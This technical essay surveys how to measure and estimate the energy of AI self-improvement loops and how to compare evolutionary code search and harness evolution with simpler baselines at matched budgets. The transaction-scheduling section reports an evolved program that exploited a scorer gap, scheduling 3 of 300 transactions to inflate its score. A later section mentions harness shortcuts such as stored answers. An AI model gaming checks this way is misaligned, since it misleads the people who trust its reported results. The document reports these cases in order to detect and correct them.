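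A self-improvement loop that runs for days has millions of these 100-millisecond windows. Errors from the gaps should mostly average out, leaving the 5 percent calibration error, unless the loop's power use varies in step with the sensor's sampling. The gaps can still distort short measurements within the loop, such as the energy one candidate uses on one task.

Many data-centre GPUs also keep a running total of the energy they use, so a program can read it before and after a job and subtract. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter instead of a one-second average of power, because the average blurs short bursts of text generation. The counter probably shares the power sensor's calibration error. Zeus, an open-source measurement tool, reads the same counter at the start and end of a marked section of code, and the related ML.ENERGY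 project publishes energy figures for open models.

Workstation and consumer cards often lack the energy counter, according to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026). On those cards, the paper's software adds up power readings instead. It labels every energy figure with the method that produced it, and if both methods fail, it records the value as missing. Recording failures as missing is a good rule for any energy log, because storing a failed reading as zero would make a run appear to use no energy.

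The same command can also measure different things on different machines. On NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU reading also included the CPU and probably its memory.

Some systems measure energy as part of a search. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes KernelPro, in which a language model rewrites GPU programs to run faster and, as a secondary goal, use less energy. To compare two versions, KernelPro fixes the GPU's clock speed, runs both versions back to back, and subtracts the roughly 77 watts that its A100 draws when idle. The measurement can't separate one part of a larger program from the rest, so KernelPro ranks candidates with an estimate based on activity counters and measures only the winners. Subtracting idle power makes sense when comparing two programs, but a loop's total should include it because the GPU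 consumed that energy during the run.

### From the GPU to the building

A GPU sensor doesn't measure the power drawn by the CPUs that run a coding loop's compilers and tests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from servers with four H100s and two CPUs. An idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, and a fully loaded CPU drew 339. If the GPUs wait while a test suite keeps both CPUs busy, the GPUs draw 290 watts and the CPUs 677, so the GPU sensors would miss 70 percent of the combined power.

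Intel's RAPL counters report CPU energy use. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 99 percent correlation between RAPL and wall power on Intel chips, but found no similar check for AMD chips. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't rule out readings that are always too low. Some machines have no CPU energy meter. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) tried seven measurement interfaces on a desktop AI computer with an NVIDIA GPU, and only the GPU reading worked.

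Estimates of a whole system's energy from GPU readings vary in accuracy. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared GPU readings with a server's wall power for two GPU models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a constant extra amount for the rest of the server. But *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) found average errors of 28.5 to 44.2 percent when it predicted total energy from GPU readings. The results probably differ because Enskat and Wiesner ran steady training on one GPU, whereas the PIE-P experiments generated text across several GPUs that had to keep exchanging data. A loop that alternates between generating, testing and waiting seems closer to the PIE-P case.

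CodeCarbon, a popular tool, automates this kind of estimate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) reports that it adds the GPU reading, the CPU reading and an estimate for memory, then multiplies the total by the data centre's PUE. If the hardware has no readable sensor, CodeCarbon assumes 50 percent of the rated power, according to *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), which also cites a finding that the tool's estimates are usually about 20 percent too low.

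Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared CodeCarbon's energy estimates with readings from a wall meter while a workstation ran 50 different models. The estimates were always too low, by up to 40 percent. Multiplying a fixed power rating by the running time did no better overall. It overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones, one of which drew 534 watts against an assumed 300. Fischer used a basic plug-in meter and filmed its display with a camera. Such meters can cost less than 10 euros, and anyone with access to the plug can use one to measure a whole machine.

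In a data centre, a meter in the rack's power distribution unit can measure the power drawn by whole servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements of one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory and power data that a cloud company had submitted to MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The manufacturer rates these servers at 10.2 kilowatts, but the most demanding training job averaged about 7.8, and estimates based on rated power were off by 27 to 37 percent. Eight H100s can draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, so even an accurate measurement of the GPUs alone would have missed at least 2.2 kilowatts, over a quarter of the server's power.

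A rack meter measures the power drawn by whatever equipment is wired through it. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes the Brookhaven set-up, in which the rack's cooling door drew power from a different distribution unit than the server. If both had used the same unit, its meter would have included the door's power in the reading for the server.

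The energy used by network switches and shared storage is harder to assign to a single job because many jobs use them at once. An operator can divide this energy among jobs by GPU-hours, but that is a convention rather than a measurement, so a report should state the rule used.

The last level is the building. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, each kilowatt-hour of computing comes with another 0.2 for cooling and losses in power distribution. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* cites an industry average of 1.58 for 2020. Fans inside a server count as computing because they are behind the server's meter, so a data centre can have a good PUE and still use a lot of electricity to move air. Multiplying computing energy by PUE to estimate the total also multiplies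 any error in the computing figure.

PUE can also help catch errors. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) examines an installation with a listed power of 180 kilowatts and computing equipment that draws about 54.5 kilowatts. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a PUE of 3.3, which is implausibly high. The paper concludes that 180 kilowatts was the capacity of the electrical supply, and that actual site power should be about 68 kilowatts.

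### Why FLOP and GPU-hours predict energy poorly

A chip's arithmetic rate can change much more than its power draw. When Enskat and Wiesner trained models on an A100 with one example at a time, the GPU reached 0.4 percent of its peak arithmetic speed and drew 189 watts. With 128 examples at a time, it reached 28.1 percent and drew 307 watts. The arithmetic rate rose about 70-fold while power rose by 62 percent, so each operation took roughly 40 times as much energy with one example at a time.

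Most of the difference comes from the time the chip spends waiting for memory, as it also does when generating text for one user at a time. Moving data and keeping the chip switched on both take power. The "GPU utilisation" percentage in monitoring software doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly shows whether the chip is doing anything. On AMD's MI210, it stayed at 100 percent for every batch size while power rose from 72 to 148 watts. Power also depends on the numbers used in the calculation. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found differences of up to 100 watts between random and constant input data, because random data makes more transistors switch.

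GPU-hours include idle time, so multiplying them by a chip's rated power can overstate energy use. The invented loop in the previous section reserved 17.8 GPU-hours but kept its chips busy for only 4.4. Multiplying 17.8 hours by a 700-watt rating gives 12.5 kWh. If the chips drew 600 watts when busy and 72.5 when idle, they used about 3.6 kWh. Power can change quickly even when every server has work to do. Vercellino and colleagues saw the power draw of a 16-server job swing between about 12 and 48 kilowatts while it was testing an image model during training.

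FLOP can predict energy use well after calibration. Newkirk and colleagues fitted a formula to their servers that predicted training power from the rate of arithmetic with an average error of 11.4 percent. Enskat and Wiesner got the error down to about 1 percent by fitting a separate line for each GPU, number format and batch size. A builder could therefore meter a few rounds and estimate the energy of the rest from their FLOP. But a self-improvement loop changes its own agent, so a calibration from the first round may no longer hold by the eightieth. A later agent may send longer prompts, run more attempts at once or wait longer for tests.

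### Estimating a run that nobody metered: BEHAVE

In *BEHAVE*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to design computer hardware. In their self-improvement loop, the model looks for its weaknesses, builds new practice tasks from public code, and trains on them. The loop started with 60 tasks and added 100. The share of hardware designs that passed on the first attempt rose from 55.0 to 75.0 percent. The paper lists GPU-hours and API costs for selected experiments but not energy use, so readers have to estimate it.

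The self-improvement run took 537.7 GPU-hours on eight H200s, or about 67 hours on one server. An H200 has a power limit of 700 watts, the same as an H100. The GPUs therefore used at most

$$537.7 \times 0.7\ \text{kW} \approx 376\ \text{kWh}$$

Multiplying by an assumed PUE of 1.2 gives about 452 kWh. The figure before multiplication is an upper limit for the GPUs, but 452 kWh isn't an upper limit for the run, because PUE applies to all the computing equipment and this calculation includes only the GPUs.

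Several things are still missing:

- The server's CPUs, memory, fans and network cards. The CPUs may matter more than usual here, because the training set-up moves part of its work to them and the program that checks designs runs many simulations.
- Shared storage and switches, and any separate machines that ran the checks.
- The calls to GPT-6 Astra that Wu and colleagues used to construct their original dataset.
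- Trial runs and anything else outside the "selected experiments".

A few assumptions give a range for the energy use of the server and its cooling. The low case assumes that the GPUs run at half their rated power and the rest of the server draws 1.2 kilowatts. The high case uses the highest average power that Newkirk and colleagues measured on a similar H100 server, and the 2020 industry-average PUE.

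| Case | Average server power | PUE | Energy for 67.2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 4.0 kW | 1.1 | About 300 kWh |
| Middle | 6.0 kW | 1.2 | About 480 kWh |
| High | 7.8 kW | 1.58 | About 830 kWh |

So 452 kWh is a reasonable guess, but it falls in the middle partly by luck. Assuming that the GPUs always ran at full power pushes the estimate up, while leaving out the rest of the server pushes it down.

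Wu and colleagues also trained the same model on a fixed set of 540 tasks. That run took 883.5 GPU-hours, and the model reached 73.3 percent. The self-improvement run used 39 percent fewer GPU-hours, but its energy saving could be larger or smaller than 39 percent because it spent some of its time writing and reviewing tasks, which may draw more or less power than training. Reading eight energy counters at the start and end of each run would have shown how much energy the GPUs saved.

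### Loops that run through a paid API

A builder who pays a provider for model calls has no meter to read. In principle, the energy is

$$E = T_{\text{new}}\,e_{\text{new}} + T_{\text{read}}\,e_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{out}}\,e_{\text{out}}$$

where the $T$s are the numbers of new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens, and each $e$ is the energy per token. The builder can log the tokens, but providers generally publish prices per token and not energy per token. Most estimates therefore borrow from the few figures that providers have released for chatbots.

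| Provider | Figure | For what | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | An average ChatGPT query | Not stated |
| Mistral, July 2025 | 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent | A 400-token response | Inference, without the user's device |
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | A median text prompt in its Gemini apps | AI chips, CPUs, memory, idle spare machines, cooling |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. An average and a median can differ a lot if a few queries are very long. Fernandez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Google's figures are hard to compare because it isn't clear what work they describe. The figures also depend on which energy use is counted. Google's falls to 0.10 watt-hours if it includes only the energy the AI chips use while active.

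Mistral reported carbon emissions of 1.14 grams per response rather than energy use. That would correspond to 3 watt-hours if generating the electricity emitted 380 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 23 watt-hours if it emitted 50 grams. Either would be far above the other two companies' figures, but the gap may come from the conversion, model size, response length or the inclusion of hardware manufacturing. Mistral also broke down the model's whole footprint, but it combined training and use in one category that accounted for 85.5 percent of the emissions. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison, who collects these disclosures on his blog, still considered Mistral's the best available and complained that the major laboratories refused to fully quantify their energy use.

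Energy per chatbot query is a poor basis for estimating an agent's energy use. OpenAI didn't say how many tokens the average ChatGPT query produces. If it produces 200, then 0.34 watt-hours per query is 1.7 watt-hours per thousand output tokens, and a loop that writes 10 million tokens would use 17 kWh. If it produces 800, the same loop would use about 4 kWh. The per-query figure is also little help in estimating the energy an agent needs to read its long, mostly cached prompts.

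Somewhat better evidence comes from Simon Couch, a heavy user of Claude Code. He estimates, in a passage quoted by Willison, that his daily use equals about 4,400 typical queries and USD 15 to 20 of tokens. At 0.34 watt-hours a query, that is 1.5 kWh a day, or 75 to 100 watt-hours per dollar. At that rate, the rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine that cost USD 281 in model calls would have used 21 to 28 kWh. This estimate is very rough because the models and prices were different.

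The bill can also give an upper limit on energy use. If the provider charged at least what the GPUs would cost to rent, at USD 2 an hour, then USD 281 bought at most about 140 GPU-hours. If each GPU and its share of the server draw one kilowatt, and the PUE is 1.2, the limit is about 170 kWh. The true figure could be higher if the provider sells below cost or has much cheaper hardware. A safer limit assumes only that the provider charges at least what it pays for electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that limit is 2,810 kWh, which is too high to be of much use.

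The energy entry for this run should read "roughly 20 to 170 kWh, estimated from the bill". The builder should also publish the token counts by type, so that others can redo the estimate if the provider releases energy figures per token.

### From energy to carbon

Carbon emissions from electricity equal the energy used multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity (the emissions per kilowatt-hour). Fischer's experiments used 20.04 kWh in Germany. At 0.38 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, they caused about 7.6 kilograms of CO₂-equivalent emissions.

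The energy estimate for the BEHAVE run is 300 to 830 kWh, so the high end is less than three times the low end. Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't have a carbon figure. If the grid could emit anywhere from 0.05 to 0.38 kilograms of carbon per kilowatt-hour, the run's emissions could be anywhere from 15 to 315 kilograms. The high end is then 21 times the low end, mostly because the server's location is uncertain.

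Carbon figures also depend on whether they count contracts for carbon-free power. Newkirk and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI chips in which running the chips caused 90 percent of their lifetime emissions, or 70 percent after the study counted such contracts. If the manufacturing emissions were the same in both cases, the contracts cut the reported emissions from electricity by about three quarters without saving any electricity. There can be good reasons to count these contracts, but they don't show whether a self-improvement loop is efficient.

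A report should give energy use in kilowatt-hours first. If it also gives carbon emissions, it should state the carbon intensity of the electricity, the location and dates of the run, and whether the figure accounts for power purchase contracts. It should list emissions from making the hardware separately, as in a life cycle assessment.

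## Comparing with simpler methods at equal cost

A builder can test whether a self-improvement loop was worth running by comparing it with a simpler method on the same tasks, using the same model and the same amount of a named resource. Several teams ran such comparisons in 2026. The simpler methods usually did about as well as the loops or better, with some large exceptions.

Many of these experiments were searches for a program that solves one problem rather than for a better agent, but they are relevant because the loop works the same way.

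### Three simple baselines

Independent sampling asks the model for many separate answers and keeps the best. If a self-improvement loop can't beat it with the same compute, building on earlier attempts was no better than making more independent ones.

In sequential refinement, the model sees an earlier attempt, usually with feedback, and tries to improve it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a very simple version. In each round, the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. With the same number of model answers, this method beat independent sampling on two of three mathematical problems and tied on the third.

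Repeated sampling can also show the model several earlier programs without selecting the good ones. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) call this sequential conditioned sampling in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. The model writes 20 programs, then 20 more after seeing three random programs from the first batch that ran successfully, along with their scores. After ten batches it starts again from scratch. A loop with an archive and careful rules for choosing parents ought to beat this method, which ignores the scores when choosing programs to show the model.

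Each method also needs a way to choose its final answer. For a mathematical construction, a short program can check the score. For a coding task with hidden tests, independent sampling needs a judge to pick one attempt, and the judge's calls should count toward the budget.

### Which resource to match

Researchers often compare methods using the same number of candidates, but a loop's candidates can use many more tokens than independent samples. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured token use in three systems that evolve programs (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). On average, one proposal took between 23,000 tokens (OpenEvolve) and 34,000 (AdaEvolve), while one independent sample took 4,100 to 6,000, depending on the task. The average ratio of proposal tokens to sample tokens was 5.7. Proposals take more tokens because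 their prompts contain the program to edit and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run, while a sample's prompt contains only the task.

A loop that makes 200 proposals therefore uses enough tokens for about 1,140 independent samples. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching some target, the chance that at least one reaches it is 18 percent with 200 samples and 68 percent with 1,140. Giving both methods the same number of model calls barely makes the comparison fairer, because calls also differ in size. A call by one evolutionary system used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as a sampling call.

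Matching methods by token count is also biased, because a proposal's extra tokens are mostly input, which is cheaper than output. Suppose a sample uses 5,000 tokens, including 3,000 output tokens, and a proposal uses 28,500 tokens, including 5,000 output tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the proposal uses 5.7 times as many tokens but costs only 2.9 times as much.

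The cost of testing can matter even more. At SIFT's prices, a proposal costs USD 0.12 and a test costs USD 6.00. If an independent sample cost USD 0.02, the money for generating and testing 100 proposals would pay for about 102 samples and their tests. Giving each method the same number of candidates instead of the same budget is therefore a serious mistake when tests are cheap, as in Oved and colleagues' experiments, but nearly harmless when each test means running an agent on a long benchmark.

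| Matched resource | When it makes sense | Methods it can favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates or model calls | Every candidate costs about the same | Those with long prompts |
| Tokens | One model does all the work and tests are cheap | Those that read little and write a lot |
| Dollars | Methods use different models | Those that suit the current price list |
| Evaluations | Testing is most of the cost | Those that make many model calls between tests |
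| Wall-clock time | There is a deadline | Those that run many attempts at once |

On the mathematical problems in Gideoni and colleagues' study, the simple methods took one to three hours each because they could run more attempts in parallel, while the evolutionary system took about ten. Giving every method the same amount of time would therefore have helped the simple ones. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write robot controllers, compares one long session with three independent sessions a third as long, but notes that these aren't equal in compute because restarts can use different numbers of tokens and simulator steps.

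A sensible rule is to match whichever resource makes up most of the cost and to report the others alongside it.

### Nine mathematical problems at USD 20 each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine problems that Google DeepMind had used to demonstrate AlphaEvolve, its program-evolving system. In one, the goal is to place 26 circles inside a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. Each method had a budget of USD 20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models.

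Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve did best on the other three, including circle packing. Many of the gaps were tiny. On circle packing, for example, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 and sequential conditioned sampling reached 2.63590. Comparing the methods at an equal number of tested programs, instead of equal spending, made the simple methods look only slightly worse.

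ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, because running all three methods cost over USD 70 per problem. One run per problem is enough to show that the simple methods are competitive, but not that they're better. Gideoni and colleagues adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour, because it wasn't competitive when run with its default settings.

They also reformulated one problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions. With the old formulation, all three methods improved the best pre-AlphaEvolve bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new one, all three reached 0.3482 for the same USD 20, so a person's decision about the search space mattered far more than the choice of search method.

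The other experiments used different budgets. On ten programming-contest problems, each method wrote 50 programs, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential conditioned sampling did at least as well as AIDE, a system built for such competitions. Independent sampling did so on only two, even with an added debugging step, which it needed because first drafts almost never ran without errors.

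In the experiment closest to self-improvement, Gideoni and colleagues searched for harnesses that would help a small model answer competition mathematics questions. Independent sampling tested 50 harnesses, and the evolutionary systems tested about as many or more. Every method's chosen harness scored over 10 percent lower on new questions than on those used for the search. All of them did worse than a plain majority vote, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer is used. Independent sampling came close to the best majority vote only after the researchers retested the most promising harnesses more carefully.

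### Prompts and starting programs

Two methods with equal budgets can still differ in how much information they are given about the task. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests putting larger circles near the centre and names software for optimising the radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three runs with a plain description of the task. Six runs are too few to measure the prompt's effect. If the prompt made no difference, four successes in six runs would still include all three standard-prompt runs one time in five.

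Giving every method the same expert prompt can also be unfair. ShinkaEvolve's hints lowered the circle-packing scores of both simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's result when it was given a different hint, a function that computes the largest possible radii exactly.

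The value of hints also varies between problems. When Beck and colleagues removed the expert advice and starting code from their method, its best circle packing was just as good. When they removed the starting code for one of Paul Erdős's problems, the results became much worse.

A starting program can also be the product of another system's search. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* that, for their reported results on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX started from programs written by another system, ALE-Agent. ALE-Agent goes through about 1,000 generations per problem. A competing method that starts from the problem statement has to do this work within its own budget.

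The safest design gives every method the same plain prompt and an uninformative starting program. A builder can then add a second comparison in which each method has its own tuned prompt, and include the resources used for tuning in that method's total.

### Six hundred runs priced in tokens

Oved and colleagues ran each of their three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, for 600 runs of 200 proposals each. They used GPT-5 mini, which also wrote 8,000 independent programs per task for comparison. The logs recorded the tokens in every call, so they could work out the best score each method would have reached at any token budget.

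Each cell in the table is the evolutionary score divided by the sampling score, so values above 1 mean evolution did better. The ranges cover the three systems.

| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heilbronn (placing points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
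| Transaction scheduling, without invalid programs | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling language model requests) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of task and system, and sampling won slightly on one. On the other three, all involving the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23 to 28 percent. The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think search helps on this problem because editing a good arrangement keeps producing better ones.

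Changing the unit had a smaller effect than the paper's title suggests. The average ratio fell only from 1.09 to 1.07, because most of evolution's advantages were already small and extra samples added little. The final doubling of the number of samples did not change the score on circle packing and raised it by 3.6 percent on Cloudcast, the largest gain on any task.

The comparison also stopped early, because the 8,000 samples ran out at 28 to 48 million tokens, while the 40 runs of one system on one task used 194 million on average. At the cut-off, evolution was still improving but sampling had levelled off. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the early cut-off favours sampling, so evolution's advantage is probably bigger at larger budgets.

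Repeating the comparison with other models gave mixed results. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage was again small on circle packing (1 to 7 percent) and large on Heilbronn (17 to 26 percent). With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its advantage on the other three tasks averaged 30 percent, compared with about 2 percent with GPT-5 mini. On Cloudcast, the ratio rose from around 1 to between 1.53 and 1.59. A builder therefore can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another, even on the same task.

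### The program that placed 3 of 300 transactions

The largest advantage in the study was originally on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as much as the best independent sample. The task is to order database transactions so that they all finish as early as possible. There are three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

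where the makespan is the total time the schedules take. A good program that scheduled everything had a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. AdaEvolve's program had a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. It had scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297.

The scoring program accepted this because it checked only that no transaction appeared twice in the schedule, not that all of them were there. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and accepted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02 because its best program had also dropped about 45 transactions. EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

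Comparing at equal tokens couldn't have exposed the problem. The ratio was 5.06 at both equal proposals and equal tokens, because AdaEvolve found the trick early, using few tokens. Keeping this one program would have raised the average ratio at equal proposals from 1.09 to about 1.35, a far larger effect on the study's result than the choice of unit had.

Only 3 of the 120 evolutionary runs on this task ended with a program that exploited a gap in the scoring, but a researcher who reports the best of many runs will report that program. Selection also spreads the exploit within a run, and in the worst case the top 69 distinct programs all used the same one. Any method that keeps high-scoring programs has this weakness, and a longer search has more chances to find a gap. A fair comparison therefore applies the same validity checks to both methods.

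### Rankings change with the number of runs

A researcher with a fixed number of proposals can divide them among many short runs or a few long ones. With $k$ runs of $t$ proposals each, the budget is $B = kt$. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same team calculated the expected best score for every split up to 40 runs of 200 proposals, using the same systems and tasks.

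On Cloudcast, EvoX came last of the three systems with one run and first with 40, while OpenEvolve fell from second to third. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX led with 40. Rankings can change this way because the best of many runs depends on how much a system's results vary. A system with a mediocre average and an occasional very good run looks poor in a single run but does well when only the best of 40 counts.

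The best way to divide the budget varied too. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. These splits count proposals rather than tokens, and later proposals tend to have longer prompts, so a token budget would probably shift the best split towards shorter runs. The transaction-scheduling results in this paper also include the invalid programs, so its rankings for that task mean little.

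*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the way a budget is divided among runs. With 512 model calls in total, spreading them over several runs and favouring the promising ones scored 0.87 on one hard task, compared with 0.74 for the best of the other methods. A comparison that fixes the total budget but gives each method a single run may therefore underrate both methods, and by different amounts.

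### Harness evolution against repeated attempts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the loops rewrite an agent's harness, so the results bear more directly on self-improvement. The researchers used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each method could make five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts.
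- Sequential refinement makes five attempts in a row, each with a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution revises one shared harness after each round of attempts at all the tasks.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

In one version of the experiment, the agents couldn't see the tasks' tests, so the model picked the best of the parallel attempts, and the other methods submitted their last attempt. In the other version, the tests guided the revisions and identified successful attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

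| Method | Without tests | With tests, score per attempt | With tests, any of five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than a single attempt with the original harness. The 0.8-point gap is probably noise, since GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score differed by 2.5 points between the two versions of the experiment (59.4 and 56.9). The 4.9-point gap between parallel sampling and harness evolution is less likely to be noise, though each result averages only two runs. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a doubled budget of ten attempts, neither kind of harness revision had a consistent lead.

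Wang and colleagues didn't count the resources used to rewrite the harness, which they describe as very small compared with those used for an attempt. Counting them would have made harness evolution look slightly worse. The "per attempt" figure for parallel sampling with tests isn't a true single-attempt score, because the tests had already picked out the successes.

A stronger objection is that the comparison undervalues a reusable harness. Parallel sampling needs five attempts on every future task, while a better harness would improve results with only one attempt per task. Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving a harness on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose a version, and trying it on the remaining 34. The original and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2 percent of those 34 tasks, so there was no gain to spread over future use.

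Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, match the cost of using the harness instead of the cost of finding it. If an evolved harness makes ten model calls per task and the original makes one, they run the original ten times and combine the answers. They then disable any shortcuts they find in the evolved harness, such as stored answers. This splits the gain $\Delta S$ into three parts:

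$$\Delta S = T + O + G$$

$T$ is the original harness's gain from the extra compute. $O$ is the part that disappears when the shortcuts are removed, and $G$ is the remainder, which is the most that could come from a better design.

In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, $T$ averaged 14 percent and $O$ 54 percent. On a test of creative answers, the extra compute alone explained between half and all of the gain. On the SWE-bench coding tasks, $G$ was between 54 and 100 percent, which looks much better for harness evolution. But two of the five harnesses behind those figures did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks, so part of $G$ may be adaptation to the tasks used in the search.

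### Where rewriting the harness paid off

Wang and colleagues found much larger benefits in long games. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games that don't tell the player the rules or the goal, and gave them 2,000 actions per game. Using sequential refinement with a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 over 25 games and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 21.1. When the agents could write their own notes, skills and tools as they played, Opus's average rose to 77.5 and Terra's to 38.2, gains of about 80 percent.

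In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra finished only one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could write only notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote some to compare symbols on the screen and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The 80 percent figure overstates how many more levels the agents could complete. The game score depends on the square of the ratio of a human's action count to the agent's, so it rises quickly when the agent uses fewer actions. The average number of levels completed rose by about 38 percent, from 4.5 to 6.2 out of 7.3 for Claude and from 3.5 to 4.8 for GPT.

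The 2,000-action budget also didn't limit thinking or tool use. Claude ran its own tools about 130 times per game, and GPT about 200 times. Matching the methods by game actions is reasonable if those are the scarce resource, as they would be for a robot that wears out, but it doesn't show that the method uses fewer tokens.

Another test used five games from a different benchmark, EdgeBench, with a 12-hour budget. Revising the harness raised the average score by 13.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5 percent with GPT-5.4, or about 11 percent overall. Scores rose on four of the five games with Claude and on three with GPT.

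These gains came from harness scaling, which adapts the harness to one game. The experiments didn't test whether a harness from one game would help in another, and they didn't include parallel sampling.

### When search pays

Search has an advantage over independent sampling when a good answer needs several improvements and the score reflects partial progress. Suppose a solution needs five improvements, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of finding any particular one. An independent sample must contain all five at once, which happens on average once in 100,000 attempts. A method that finds and keeps them one at a time needs about ten attempts per improvement, or 50 in total. Even if each of its attempts uses six times as much compute as an independent sample, the whole search uses the same compute as 300 samples.

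If the solution needs only one improvement, both methods need about ten attempts, and the search uses six times as much compute. Search also loses its advantage if the test gives only a pass or fail, because that result doesn't show when three of the five improvements are in place.

This fits the experiments fairly well. The Heilbronn problem and the games reward partial progress and leave room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, the agents already solved about two thirds of the tasks in one attempt. Wang and colleagues found that harness changes mostly recorded fixes a capable agent could rediscover on its own, while the hardest tasks stayed unsolved.

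Much of the benefit of search may come from refining programs rather than from complex search methods. Xu and colleagues compared six methods on 40 ALE-Bench problems, with 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem (about USD 4), and published their predictions before running the experiment. In the table, "short refinement chains" are chains of six programs in which the model writes the first from the problem statement alone and then makes five revisions. FlashEvolve, the study's own method, starts most later chains from the best program so far.

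| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short refinement chains | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| One long refinement chain | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, reimplemented | 27 | 1,402 |

Independent sampling tested the most programs but never revised them. ShinkaEvolve revised its programs, but examples from its archive filled almost half of each prompt, so it could test only 27 within the token budget. The short chains beat both by more than 130 points, and the 18-point gap between the top two could easily be chance. ShinkaEvolve ran with its default settings, which Gideoni and colleagues had found uncompetitive on other problems, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. Even with twice the token budget, it was still 108 points behind FlashEvolve.

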